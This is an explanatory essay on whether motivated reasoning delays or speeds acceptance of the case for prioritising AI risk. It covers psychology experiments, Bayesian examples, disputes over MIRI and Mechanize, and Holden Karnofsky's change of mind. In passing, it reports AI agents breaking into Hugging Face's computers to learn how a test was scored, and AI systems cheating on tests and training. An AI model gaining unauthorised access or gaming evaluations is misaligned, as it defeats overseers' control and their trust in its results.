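Both experiments fit Thomas Gilovich's contrast between asking "Can I believe this?" about good news and "Must I believe this?" about bad news. In *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*, Dawson, Gilovich and Regan tested whether the stricter question also makes people better at logic. They gave 44 Cornell University students a questionnaire that showed each whether their emotions were stable or changeable. The students then considered a supposed theory about a group of monks and rabbis. Some had to test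 the rule that everyone in the group with stable emotions had died early, and others had to test the same rule for changeable emotions.

Each student saw four cards, each describing a different man, with his emotional type on one side and whether he died early or late on the other. The visible sides read "stable", "changeable", "early death" and "late death". To test the rule about stable emotions, a student had to turn over "stable", in case that man had died late, and "late death", in case that man had been stable. Most people miss the "late death" card and look for cases that fit the rule. Only 2 of the 20 students who had nothing to fear from their rule chose correctly, compared with 11 of the 24 whose rule implied that they might die young.

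Reluctance can improve a person's reasoning. An altruist who resents the case for prioritizing superintelligence may well find its real weaknesses, so other people should listen to her objections. But her reluctance can distort her comparison of causes if she asks whether she must believe the case for superintelligence, and only whether she can go on believing the case for her present work. She might then find, say, five flaws in the first case and none in the second. Even if all five are real, her ranking may be wrong because she never looked for flaws in the case for her own work.

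### Well-informed readers

In his chapter on bias, Yudkowsky discusses confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already thinks. He begins with another of Peter Wason's puzzles, in which Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed a rule and let them find it by proposing other sets of three. Someone who guessed "numbers rising by two" would try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, and confidently announce that rule. The actual rule was any three rising numbers, and only about a fifth of people got it right the first time. These people had no reason to prefer one rule to another, and Yudkowsky expects the bias to be stronger when people are attached to their answer, as they are in politics.

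*Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006) reports two experiments on motivated reasoning, with 126 and 136 students at Stony Brook University in New York. The students considered arguments about gun control and affirmative action, with repeated instructions to be fair. In one task, they could choose eight of 16 arguments to read, seeing only each argument's source, such as the National Rifle Association, before choosing. In the other, they rated the strength of four arguments for a policy and four against it from 0 to 100. Earlier groups of students had found the two sides about equally strong.

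The students who knew most about politics chose arguments from their own side 70 to 75 per cent of the time. On average, well-informed opponents of gun control read six arguments from their own side and two from the other. Students rated the arguments they agreed with as stronger, and the well-informed spent noticeably longer reading the ones they disagreed with. When Taber and Lodge asked students in the second experiment to list their thoughts on four of the eight arguments they had rated, most of those on unwelcome arguments were criticisms. After reading a balanced set of arguments on affirmative action, the best-informed third held views about 27 per cent more extreme than before. Students who knew little or didn't feel strongly showed much less bias.

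Yudkowsky concludes that knowledge can make a biased person worse, because it gives her more ways to attack whatever she dislikes. If so, effective altruists would be at particular risk, because they read a lot and enjoy finding holes in arguments. But the well-informed groups in Taber and Lodge's experiments were small, with only about 20 students for each policy in each study. Across all the students, the extra reading time was a second or two and narrowly missed statistical significance. Taber and Lodge also admit that several earlier attempts failed to show that balanced evidence makes people more extreme.

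The same section of Yudkowsky's chapter contains a story about how early people make up their minds. The psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky asked 24 colleagues, who were each choosing between two job offers, how likely they were to take each one. On average, they gave the offer they favoured a 66 per cent chance, but all except one took it. An altruist who thinks she is still deciding whether to change careers may have made up her mind some time ago.

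### How a small bias becomes a long delay

Suppose a reader starts with even odds on a claim. She then meets four pieces of evidence, two that favour the claim by 4 to 1 and two that count against it by the same amount. A fair reader multiplies the odds:

4 × 4 × ¼ × ¼ = 1,

and stays at 50 per cent. Now suppose she would rather the claim were false and gives the unwelcome items half their proper weight. Weights of evidence add up on a logarithmic scale, so halving the weight of a 4 to 1 item turns it into a 2 to 1 item. Her odds are now

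2 × 2 × ¼ × ¼ = ¼,

or 20 per cent. She has read everything and counted every item in the right direction, yet a balanced set of evidence has made her more confident in what she wanted to believe.

Further evidence may not correct her. The table shows how two readers who start at 50 per cent would respond to twelve equally strong pieces of evidence.

| Items that favour the claim, out of 12 | Fair reader | Reader who halves unwelcome items |
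|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 1.5% |
| 8 | 99.6% | 50% |
| 9 | over 99.9% | 89% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 98% |

If three-quarters of the evidence favours the claim and one item arrives each month, the fair reader reaches odds of 16 to 1 after four months, while the biased reader needs sixteen months. If only two-thirds of the evidence favours the claim, the fair reader still soon becomes almost certain, but the biased reader ends where she began, however long she reads. These figures exaggerate how fast anyone should become certain about AI, because one item of evidence often repeats another. But they show that a bias too mild for a person to notice can cause a delay of any length, and that the delay is longest when the evidence is mixed.

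### What accepting the case can cost

The skills and contacts of the engineer who spent ten years learning to build clean water systems, which career advisers call career capital, are much less useful in AI safety. She can avoid giving them up by asking for more proof that superintelligence will be dangerous, and since nobody can prove this, she can keep asking indefinitely. Her request sounds cautious, but Yudkowsky pointed out in 2001 that the cautious assumption depends on the job: someone forecasting a toll bridge's income should assume half the expected traffic, while the bridge's engineer should assume ten times the expected traffic, most of it heavy lorries. A donor who waits for proof lowers her risk of believing something false, but may not be doing anything to reduce the danger.

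She may also feel that leaving the villages where she has worked would betray them. She can avoid the question by ending her inquiry when it suits her. Suppose the case is sound, each article she reads has an 80 per cent chance of supporting it, and she stops the first time the articles against it outnumber those in favour. She then has a 25 per cent chance of rejecting the case, mostly because the first article might be sceptical. If she does reject it, she will have judged every article fairly, but she would almost certainly have accepted the case if she had kept reading.

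Reputation works differently, because it affects what people say before it affects what they think. One writer worried about AI imagined five people to illustrate why people dismiss the danger. A young researcher has prepared slides on extinction for a technology conference, but skips them for fear of looking foolish after two senior speakers say that everything is under control. Keeping quiet makes her feel dishonest, so to feel better she persuades herself that the senior speakers must know best. In the same story, a manager who hopes that AI will pay for his family's new house avoids the subject to protect his job, and a scientist who has always coped with fear by denying it gets angry when a journalist asks about the danger.

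The other two need no such motive. One cannot picture how the disaster would happen, and the other has seen so many excitable activists that he no longer listens to anyone who sounds like them. Their reasons are closer to the availability heuristic and to judging a subject by a general feeling about it. Counting all five as motivated reasoning would be a mistake, because a clear description of how people might lose control could help the man who cannot picture it but do nothing for the manager.

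Accepting the case can disturb anyone's peace of mind, whatever their job, and the easiest way to avoid that is not to look into it. Most people at risk of Huntington's disease, an incurable inherited illness, choose not to take the genetic test for it. That can be sensible when the result would change nothing. An altruist who avoids reading about AI because it keeps her awake has less excuse if what she learned would change where she gives her money.

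Finally, accepting the case may bring a duty to act on it, and people sometimes deny a problem because they dislike the remedy. In 2014 the psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay showed American Republicans a scientific statement about global warming together with a proposed solution. When the solution relied on the free market, 55 per cent agreed with the statement, compared with 22 per cent when it involved government regulation, even though the solution has no bearing on how fast the planet is warming. Similarly, someone who hates the idea of governments controlling computer chips may look for reasons to think that AI will be harmless, and so may someone who expects to feel obliged to resign from their job if they believed otherwise.

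An economist in Zurich's effective altruism group described several of these pressures after he moved from development economics to AI policy. He gave up much of the value of his years in poor countries, his internships and his contacts. He also lost a job that strangers admired and part of his self-image as someone who cared about the developing world. He noticed how many respectable ways there were to avoid the change. He could indefinitely put off deciding how much future people count, or say that development suited him better, although a 23-year-old can adapt to most kinds of work. He went through each argument hoping one would lead back to development.

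Before he switched, he designed a workshop in which people try to name the motives behind their choice of cause. He did this partly to push himself into a decision, and he finally switched during a retreat with other effective altruists. The workshop is a good exercise, but his story is weak evidence about how often such motives delay people. He told it after changing his mind, when his earlier doubts were bound to look like excuses. He also admits that his friends in the movement approved of the switch, which put pressure on him to make it.

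### The same behaviour without a motive

People with no preference about the conclusion could also produce most of these experiments' results. They may reach flattering conclusions because those conclusions are more plausible given what they already believe. Kunda reports that critics made this point so effectively in the 1970s that some psychologists thought nobody could ever settle the matter.

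Suppose a woman gives a claim a 1 per cent chance of being true, and then reads an analysis supporting it, of a kind that is right nine times in ten. By Bayes' rule, her new credence should be

(0.01 × 0.9) ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 8%.

She should therefore think it 92 per cent likely that the analysis is wrong, so it makes sense for her to spend an hour looking for the mistake. Someone who started at 50 per cent would now think it 90 per cent likely that the analysis is right, and could reasonably read it once and move on. Edwards and Smith (1996) found that people spend longer on arguments that conflict with their beliefs and judge them to be weaker, as we would expect from this calculation.

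The saliva test can be read the same way. Most healthy young people have good reason to think they are healthy, so a bad result is more likely to be wrong than a good one is, and it is sensible to repeat the test. Taber and Lodge also accept that scepticism may be rational when a person has thought hard about her view and the new arguments come from political opponents. But they add that someone who distorts all new information to fit her view can no longer learn from the world. The woman in the example should raise her credence from 1 to 8 per cent, even if she still thinks the claim is probably false. If her credence falls after she has found nothing wrong with the analysis, her prior belief no longer explains her response.

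Another experiment tried to separate motives from beliefs. Researchers asked some people what they would think about a political issue if a certain fact were true, and told others that it was true. The first group said the fact would change their minds considerably. The second group gave the same answers as people who had heard nothing, mainly when the fact went against their politics. This looks like motivated reasoning, unless they simply didn't believe the researchers. Either way, it would help an altruist to write down what would change her mind before she learns whether it has happened.

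There is less support for the idea that intelligence makes motivated reasoning worse. Dan Kahan and colleagues tested 1,111 Americans, some of whom got a puzzle about a skin cream. In one version, 223 of the 298 people who used the cream got better, as did 107 of the 128 who did not. The cream appears to do harm, even though 223 is by far the largest number, because 75 per cent of its users recovered compared with 84 per cent of the others. Other participants saw the same numbers in a table about handgun bans and crime. They solved the puzzle more often when the right answer suited their politics, and this difference was greatest among those who were best with numbers. Kahan called the effect motivated numeracy. In 2021 another team repeated the experiment, using a plan published in advance, and did not find that numerical skill increased the bias. This does not undo the results on political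 knowledge, which is different from skill with numbers, but it is a reason not to assume that clever sceptics of AI risk are the most biased ones.

### Why people say they reject AI risk

The most direct evidence about AI comes from a survey on a one-sentence statement that hundreds of researchers and executives signed in May 2023. The statement said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. In an earlier poll by the same research group, 59 per cent of Americans agreed with it and 26 per cent disagreed. The group then asked another 1,101 Americans for their reasons and sorted the answers of the 342 who disagreed into categories, allowing an answer to fall into more than one.

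| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

Most of these are objections to the premises about timing, danger or priority. People who think other problems matter more may still accept that AI is dangerous, and the wording of the statement invited them to compare that danger with nuclear war. The answer that AI is not a threat yet doesn't show that work can wait, since a danger ten years away may need work now. People who gave this answer could be assuming that there will be time to respond later. Very few dismissed the subject as science fiction, although campaigners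 often worry that the public will.

The survey cannot show whether wishes influenced these answers. The researchers warn that people may not know why they disagree, and on Kunda's account a motivated reasoner would sincerely give a reasonable argument. For example, younger people were more likely than older people to say that other problems came first (43 per cent against 28 per cent), and many of those who said so mentioned climate change. They may have been defending a cause they already felt loyal to, or they may have thought climate change more urgent. In any case, hardly any of them would have had to change jobs if they had agreed.

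Researchers who study how to campaign about AI have suggested a different motive, the fear of death. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to move people to act, and those about existential risk had the least, in every demographic group. The researchers suggest that people defend themselves against reminders that they will die. Their evidence for this comes from other subjects, such as conversations about cancer care, and a large multi-laboratory replication of a classic experiment on reminders of death found no effect. The researchers also suggest that people underestimate exponential growth and take less interest in dangers unlike any they have experienced. Neither of these explanations involves a motive, and the message test could not distinguish between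 the three.

In 2023, sceptics and concerned experts argued at length about the risk, and the sceptics' estimates hardly moved. This is some evidence against motivated reasoning as the main explanation, because most of the sceptics were superforecasters, who were known for their accuracy and probably had no career in another cause to protect. They may have been attached to their earlier forecasts, but they had less to lose by changing their minds than a water engineer would.

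The evidence that motives delay acceptance among altruists with a great deal to lose consists of experiments on other subjects and the testimony of people who changed their minds, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. No published experiment appears to have varied how much people would have to give up by accepting the case. In a simple version, researchers could give the same arguments about superintelligence to two groups of water engineers, after telling one group that AI safety organisations urgently needed water engineers and the other that they would have to retrain from the beginning. If the second group found the arguments weaker, the engineers' existing beliefs about AI could not explain the difference.

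## Motives for believing the case, and why motives do not settle it

Motives can also make people accept the case too easily. A water engineer who puts superintelligence first may have to give up ten years of training, while a young programmer may gain a well-paid job, a circle of friends and the hope of helping to save the world with skills she already has.

A mathematician and computer scientist who had considered a career in AI safety gave up the idea after deciding that most of her belief in the danger came from biased thinking. She wrote that people with her skills already had money, enjoyable work and public respect, so the only thing left for her to want was cosmic significance. Work on existential risk offered that, because her efforts might decide whether the universe ended up lifeless or full of happy people.

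### A belief traced to its causes

She also blamed the words people use, such as when they talk about a self-driving car as if it were a well-meaning cab driver who sometimes makes mistakes. She preferred to call it a "pre-driven" car, because its makers have worked out its responses beforehand. She thought people should trust it as they trust a bridge, which does what its engineers built it to do and fails badly in conditions they did not foresee. She had not yet found an argument for AI risk that still convinced her once she had reworded it this way.

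Rewording is a good habit, and it exposes arguments that depend on picturing a resentful robot, but much of the case survives it. Instead of saying that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to find out how a test was scored, one can say that programs OpenAI had trained sent commands that gave them unauthorised access to another company's computers. Hugging Face would have been just as alarmed by that description. The comparison with a bridge also suits hand-written rules better than trained models, whose behaviour developers often cannot predict.

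She also suspected that the way numbers are written affects people's estimates. People write the possible number of future lives as a power of ten, such as 10⁵⁸, but the chance of a catastrophe as a percentage. A large exponent looks normal, while a percentage with thirty zeros after the decimal point looks absurd, so people may settle on something like 1 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey of American graduates suggests that she was right about the effect of the format.

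### One chance in 10⁵⁰

She then suggested that safety work has less than a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of being effective, though she called her draft of the argument very rough. That is about the chance of correctly calling 166 coin tosses in a row. Powers of ten have the opposite fault from percentages, because they make extreme claims too easy to write. Changing 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁵⁰ takes one more keystroke and makes the probability 10⁴⁵ times smaller.

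Any argument for such a figure might contain a mistake. Suppose there is one chance in a million that hers does, and that safety work would in that case have one chance in a thousand of succeeding. The overall chance of success is then at least

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹,

which is 10⁴¹ times her figure. To defend 10⁻⁵⁰, she would need to be so sure of her reasoning that the chance of a mistake was below one in 10⁴⁷.

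People are far less reliable than that. The draft chapter *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006) describes an experiment in which people picked the more common of two causes of death and gave the odds that they were right.

| Odds they gave of being right | Correct answers if the odds were accurate | Actual correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1 | 99% | 73% |
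| 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% | 81% |
| 10,000 to 1 | 99.99% | 87% |
| 1,000,000 to 1 or more | at least 99.9999% | 90% |

A tiny probability is credible when it comes from a well-tested model, but nobody has such a model of AI research.

One reader understood part of her argument to be that if AI catastrophes were likely and could reach any part of the universe, one that began elsewhere should already have killed us. Our survival is some evidence against machines that spread everywhere, if other civilisations exist to build them. If humans are alone, or too far away for such machines to have arrived yet, we would expect to have survived anyway. The argument also does not apply to a machine that kills its makers without spreading through space.

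Even if 10⁻⁵⁰ were correct, the calculation she distrusted would still give 100 million expected lives, because it multiplies that figure by Bostrom's 10⁵⁸ lives. That result is a good reason to distrust such calculations, but the case based on people now alive does not use them.

Noticing her biases gave her a good reason to re-examine the case, but it did not show whether the case was correct. Someone who discards three bad reasons for a belief still has to examine its premises. She offered to write about those separately.

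### The end of the world as an old story

*ASI existential risk*, an essay on why well-informed people disagree about AI, quotes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's remark that the fear of extinction "has all the hallmarks of a millenarian apocalypse cult". The sociologist James Hughes took such comparisons seriously in his chapter for Bostrom and Ćirković's collection. He defines millennialism as the expectation that the present world will end and a perfect one will replace it. He finds it in Christianity, Buddhism, Islam and revolutionary socialism, which holds that capitalism must ruin everyone before the workers' paradise can begin.

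Hughes sees the same pattern in some writing about machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec imagined robot descendants who would consume any person too slow to leave Earth and keep up with them, much as some Christians expect the unsaved to be left behind to suffer. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that machines with wills of their own would emerge by 2023. Hughes cites the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who observed that most people who predict technology will let them transcend their bodies expect this to happen within their own lifetimes.

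He warns of four mistakes: the utopian assumption that progress will turn out well, the apocalyptic assumption that it will end in disaster, the fatalist belief that nothing people do can change the outcome, and the messianic belief that one person, group or project has a unique role in saving everyone. People have made all four about AI. For example, a researcher who believes that only her own laboratory can build superintelligence safely is making the messianic mistake, unless she has good evidence that the others cannot.

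To guard against these mistakes, Hughes recommends that people ask whether they have ignored contrary facts or analyses. He also recommends asking what ordinary politics could achieve, because all four kinds of believer tend to underrate it. Believers may divide everyone into friends and enemies, and then accept authoritarian leaders or violence because the stakes seem to justify them. He prefers rules that cover a whole field of technology to campaigns against particular scientists or companies, which can make them targets.

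His best example of useful alarm is the millennium bug. Many old programs stored the year as two digits, and engineers feared the programs would fail when 1999 became 2000. Some people bought guns and emergency generators. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs and new equipment, and 1 January 2000 passed quietly. Many analysts think the repairs prevented serious failures, though others doubt they were worth the cost. The fault in the software was real even though the survivalists' reaction to it fitted an ancient pattern.

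Hughes accepts that great pessimism can be realistic, as it was during the Cuban missile crisis. The long record of failed doomsday prophecies is a good reason to give a new one low credence at first, but that record matters much less once people can examine how the disaster is supposed to happen.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu make a more useful comparison with religion in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), their reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The three founded Mechanize, a company that works to speed up AI development. They call the book's method "more theology than science" because it makes claims about machines that do not exist and offers no predictions about those that do. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a friendly chatbot has been trained to appear friendly. Barnett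 and his colleagues answer that a person who brings home-made cookies to the office could be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe this without specific evidence.

This objection is about the evidence, so it would be equally strong whoever made it. One reader of Barnett and colleagues replied that some dangers may appear only in very capable systems, and that a logical argument is a reason for concern even before anyone can test it. That is fair, but people who rely on such an argument should be careful about what they count as confirmation. Barnett and colleagues had already accepted that AI systems would find ways to cheat on their training and tests. The break-in at Hugging Face eight months later therefore fits both their milder expectations and the theory that AI will kill everyone.

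### Who profits

*ASI existential risk* reports that people often put the whole disagreement down to self-interest. They say that those who fear AI want publicity and donations for their non-profits, and that those who dismiss the danger want to get richer. The Mechanize essay led to a dispute of this kind after somebody reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2026. One commenter wrote that companies trying to speed up AI had so much money at stake that people should discount their views, as they would a tobacco company's.

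Another replied that the same logic applied to MIRI, which he said paid Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, and would probably lose its donations if they announced that AI was safe. Their defenders thought the two men could earn as much elsewhere, whereas Barnett would probably become a billionaire if Mechanize succeeded. One defender claimed that an endorsement from Yudkowsky and Soares would be worth billions of dollars to an AI company. Somebody else offered to bet $10,000 that Anthropic would not pay $3 billion for it, but the two could not agree on how to settle the bet.

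Barnett answered that he had argued against AI risk in public since at least 2023, before he had any plan to start the company, and that keeping quiet would have been better for business. Yudkowsky said a donor had given him some savings partly so he could afford to change his mind, and that he had already changed his institute's mission twice without losing his job. Another participant complained that only one comment had dealt with the essay's arguments.

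According to figures quoted in the discussion, METR pays senior researchers up to $450,000 a year. A programmer might earn less at METR than at an AI company, but very few charities that distribute malaria nets could pay her nearly as much. If she is deciding between causes, the relevant comparison is with the charities, and METR's higher pay gives her a motive to believe that AI comes first.

Barnett thinks that people overestimate the influence of money and underestimate that of friends. Some billionaires support higher taxes on the rich. One billionaire's support hardly ever changes what he has to pay, so he can adopt the opinion his friends admire at almost no cost. Someone whose friends all work on AI safety may be able to adopt their opinion just as easily. One forum writer who was trying to estimate the risk admitted feeling pressure from the people around him to accept an argument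 that Carlsmith's step-by-step method was biased.

Pride can also keep a pessimist from changing her mind. Violet Hour, a pseudonymous writer on the same forum, points out that people who predict disaster often say, sincerely, that they would love to be wrong. They would welcome a discovery that made AI safe, but they may be much less pleased to learn that the danger was never there, because that would mean they had reasoned badly and their projects had achieved less than they thought.

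### What a motive can and cannot show

A locksmith who says that your lock is faulty will earn money if you believe him. He might therefore say so even if the lock was sound, but his motive doesn't affect whether the lock works, and you can check that by trying the door. Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy.

His motive does matter if you cannot reach the door and have to take his word for it. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a certain AI system is dangerous, and she hears someone say it is dangerous. The table uses invented figures to show how much she should change her estimate.

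| Who says that it is dangerous | Chance he would say so if it were | Chance he would say so if it were not | Her new credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher with nothing to gain | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| A researcher whose job depends on alarm | 95% | 60% | 15% |
| Someone who would say so in any case | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| An employee who risks his job by saying so | 50% | 2% | 74% |

None of these motives makes a warning evidence of safety, so her credence should fall below 10 per cent only if she learns something else. She might learn, for example, that a well-paid advocate can produce only bad arguments. He has every reason to look for good ones, so there may not be any.

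People can also accuse someone of bias in a way that no evidence could count against. When Barnett explained that he had formed his views before he stood to profit from them, one commenter replied that this only showed he was not lying, and that people who deceive themselves will give up a lot to protect a flattering picture of who they are. Some people surely do. But if Barnett had changed his views after founding the company, his critics would have called that a sign of bias too, so the order of events can't support the accusation. Critics can treat safety researchers the same way by saying that those who accept high salaries want money and those who refuse them want admiration.

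An accusation of motivated reasoning is better if it includes a prediction. Someone might claim that AI researchers lower their estimates of the danger when they receive shares in an AI company, or when they leave a safety organisation for an unrelated job. Surveying researchers before and after the change could test this.

After describing Taber and Lodge's experiments, Yudkowsky tells readers that he may have harmed them by giving them one more fault to find in other people. Someone who learns that most people are overconfident, but remembers it only when she disagrees with others, will become more skeptical of their evidence but not of her own. For this reason, he avoids discussing research on overconfidence with anyone he hasn't first warned about confirmation bias, and he tells readers to watch for bias in themselves above all.

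He considers some accusations harder to abuse than others. A critic who accuses somebody of the conjunction fallacy has to say which details make the story improbable, and this brings the conversation back to the facts. But a critic can accuse somebody of longing for cosmic significance without mentioning AI.

### Checks that work from either side

Simply warning people about a bias seldom helps, as with the jurors in the drawbridge experiment. People do better with a specific task.

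Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested such a task in *Considering the Opposite* (1984). They chose students who strongly supported or opposed the death penalty and gave them two studies, one suggesting it deterred murder and one suggesting it did not. Students given ordinary instructions thought the study they agreed with was better research, and ended up with more extreme views. Asking students to be as fair as a judge made little difference. The psychologists asked another group to consider, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if its results had been the opposite. These students rated the two studies much more evenly, and their views did not become more extreme.

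In later experiments, thinking of reasons against a number also weakened its effect as an anchor. But trying to list too many can increase bias. In one study, people who had to think of ten other ways a historical conflict could have ended showed more hindsight bias than those who had to think of two, probably because they found ten so difficult that the real outcome seemed inevitable. Thinking of opposing reasons is the best-supported of the checks, although most of the evidence comes from short experiments in which nobody's career was at stake.

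Suppose the water engineer reads that AI agents wrote two research papers and that the researchers who did the original studies rejected both. She takes this as strong evidence that AI cannot do research. She should ask what she would have thought if those researchers had accepted both papers. If she would have objected that two papers were too few to prove anything, then two rejections do not prove much either.

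A programmer who has just taken a job in AI safety can do the same with the break-in at Hugging Face. Suppose he had thought there was a 10 per cent chance that agents of this kind would become uncontrollable, and that a break-in was 40 per cent likely in that case and 10 per cent likely otherwise. The news should raise his credence to 31 per cent. If the agents had stayed within their limits, he should have lowered it to 7 per cent. If he would instead have kept it at 10 per cent, saying that the agents were hiding their intentions, he should not raise it after the break-in.

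Both can also write down in advance what would change their minds. The engineer might decide to double her credence in AGI by 2040 if, by the end of 2027, reviewers accept several papers that agents have written without help. The programmer might decide to halve his estimate of the danger if, over two years, agents become more capable but break their limits less often. They should name the date and the size of the change, and show the note to someone who disagrees with them, because a private promise is easy to reinterpret.

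The evidence for this check comes mostly from science. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin looked at large American trials of treatments for heart disease. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a benefit. After that, researchers had to register in advance what they would measure, and only 2 of 25 trials did. Other things also changed in those years, and a public register is harder to ignore than a note to oneself. Even one of the best cruxes that forecasters found in 2023 was expected to close little of the gap between them, so the check may not change anyone's mind dramatically.

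People can also ask whether they would accept evidence of the same quality for a conclusion they liked more or less. If the engineer wants proof that AI safety work lowers the risk of extinction, she should check whether she has equally good proof that her own projects save lives. She may well have it, since researchers can measure illness before and after a village gets clean water. The programmer should imagine a charity he dislikes asking for money based on a rough guess, if he is content with a similar guess that $1 billion would lower the risk by 0.01 percentage points. The death-penalty experiment gives some support for this check because its instructions were very similar, but the students were comparing two studies on one subject, which is easier than comparing two causes.

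Finally, they can consider whether the case is true before they ask what it would oblige them to do. The experiment on Republicans and climate policy suggests that people often mix up the two questions. It does not show that people can separate the questions by trying, so this check has the weakest support. The engineer could estimate the danger as if she were advising a stranger with no career to lose, and only then think about her own work. She might conclude that superintelligence is the bigger problem but that she can still do more good by building water systems. The programmer could imagine that his employer had offered him the same salary and colleagues to work on preventing pandemics. If AI then seems less dangerous to him, his job was probably part of the reason he believed it was dangerous.

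## People who changed their minds, and what moved them

Some people who resisted the case for making superintelligence a priority, or struggled to decide about it, have written about what held them back. Few other sources describe how people with something at stake reach a view about AI. Holden Karnofsky's account is the easiest to check because he also published his earlier opinions while he still held them.

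### Holden Karnofsky and the silence of the experts

Karnofsky first heard about the danger from AI in 2007, the year he and Elie Hassenfeld started GiveWell. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) summarises how he went from doubting that donors should fund work on it to urging them to. In the longer version, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he writes that he found the subject fascinating from the start, and accepted that very powerful AI was possible, that it could transform society, and that there was no particular reason to expect it to share human values.

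A post he wrote at the time on GiveWell's blog (2010) supports his memory. He wrote that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off. He also wrote that Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute (now MIRI) was not a strong opportunity for a donor. So five years before his reversal, he already accepted much of the argument about danger but rejected the premise that extra money would help.

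He had several reasons for this. The institute's staff seemed to overrate themselves, since they thought they might build AGI on their own, well ahead of everyone else. Many supporters told him the goal was so important that even a tiny chance of success made the institute the best charity, an argument he rejected. Above all, hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed the institute's ideas. He felt unqualified to judge them himself, and assumed that computer scientists had strong objections they hadn't bothered to write down.

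In 2011 Holden Karnofsky looked for an objection to the case for prioritizing superintelligence, and he thought he had found one. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints the relevant part of his 2012 critique of the institute, which distinguishes a tool from an agent. Google Maps, his example of a tool, plans routes far better than he can, but it only displays a route, and the driver decides whether to take it. Karnofsky thought developers might build much more powerful AI in the same way, and nobody at the institute had convinced him that they would build agents instead. His friends in technical jobs found the idea natural.

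The critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, drew a long discussion. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, agreed with the critique's points about past mismanagement and admitted that the institute had not clearly answered some of the other objections in writing, including the one about tools. Yudkowsky thought that calling a program a tool did little to make it easier to design safely. A systems administrator described writing programs that answered a question and, once the answers were reliable, letting them act on those answers with as little human input as possible. AI companies have since done much the same with language models.

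Karnofsky began to doubt his explanation for the experts' silence when he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked in machine learning. He gathered that their colleagues mostly had no interest in the subject or avoided it for fear of looking unserious, and didn't seem to have a particular rebuttal.

*Superintelligence*, published in 2014, tested the explanation further. Karnofsky had skimmed the book beforehand and thought its message was close to what the institute had been saying for years without much success. He would have confidently predicted that AI researchers would ignore it or attack it. Instead, public figures praised it, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell agreed that alignment was a real problem. None of the AI researchers who criticised it used Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents. His friends told him that many of the book's points were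 new to their colleagues.

Early in 2015 he heard reports from a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico, which convinced him that the experts had no decisive objection they hadn't yet voiced. He had also learned more about reinforcement learning, in which developers train a system by rewarding what it does, and suspected that this might make agents easier to build than tools. He concluded that no academic field covered the danger, because it mixed technical and social questions outside anyone's normal work.

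Even then, he didn't immediately decide that donors should put AI first. He worried the publicity that had convinced him might have convinced other donors too, leaving little for him to add. During 2015 Open Philanthropy examined a research programme run by the Future of Life Institute, helped pay for it, and then commissioned a survey of the whole field. He also came to expect powerful AI sooner. In 2016 he called the cause an outstanding opportunity, and Open Philanthropy later became one of its largest funders.

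### How much the silence should have counted

Karnofsky did not put numbers on his reasoning, but invented ones show how much depended on a single assumption. Suppose he started with a 20 per cent credence that the danger was real. He expected experts to speak up about a real danger, so suppose he thought their silence was 10 per cent likely if it was real and 90 per cent likely if it was not. His credence after noticing the silence should be

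(0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 2.7%.

He then learned that most experts would probably have kept quiet anyway. If silence is 80 per cent likely even when the danger is real, the result is

(0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 18%.

His credence rises almost sevenfold, although he has learned nothing new about AI. He has only learned something about the people who study it.

This takes him nearly back to where he started, so he needed other evidence to go higher. Suppose he thought the reception of *Superintelligence* was three times more likely if the danger was real than if it wasn't. That would raise his credence from 18 to 40 per cent. But three to one may be too high. If researchers had thought so little about the subject that their silence wasn't evidence, their failure to produce a good objection in the book's first few months isn't much evidence either.

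Anyone who doubts an argument because experts are silent about it can do roughly what Karnofsky did and find out whether the experts have considered it and what they think is wrong with it. He could have done this sooner. He says he now gives less weight to a lack of endorsements and is willing to spend more time on strange but important ideas, though he still wants to investigate them thoroughly before betting on them.

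### Whether Karnofsky had a motive

At the time, many of the people Karnofsky argued with thought he was rejecting their ideas simply because they sounded absurd. He grants that this may have been a factor, even a major one, but says he knew about the risk and thought hard about it. He also distrusted his attraction to their ideas, because he enjoyed their style of argument and suspected that he and they both gave too much weight to anything expressed in it. To correct for this, he tried to think more like people with conventional achievements. This was a sensible precaution against believing the case too easily, but it probably also delayed his acceptance of it.

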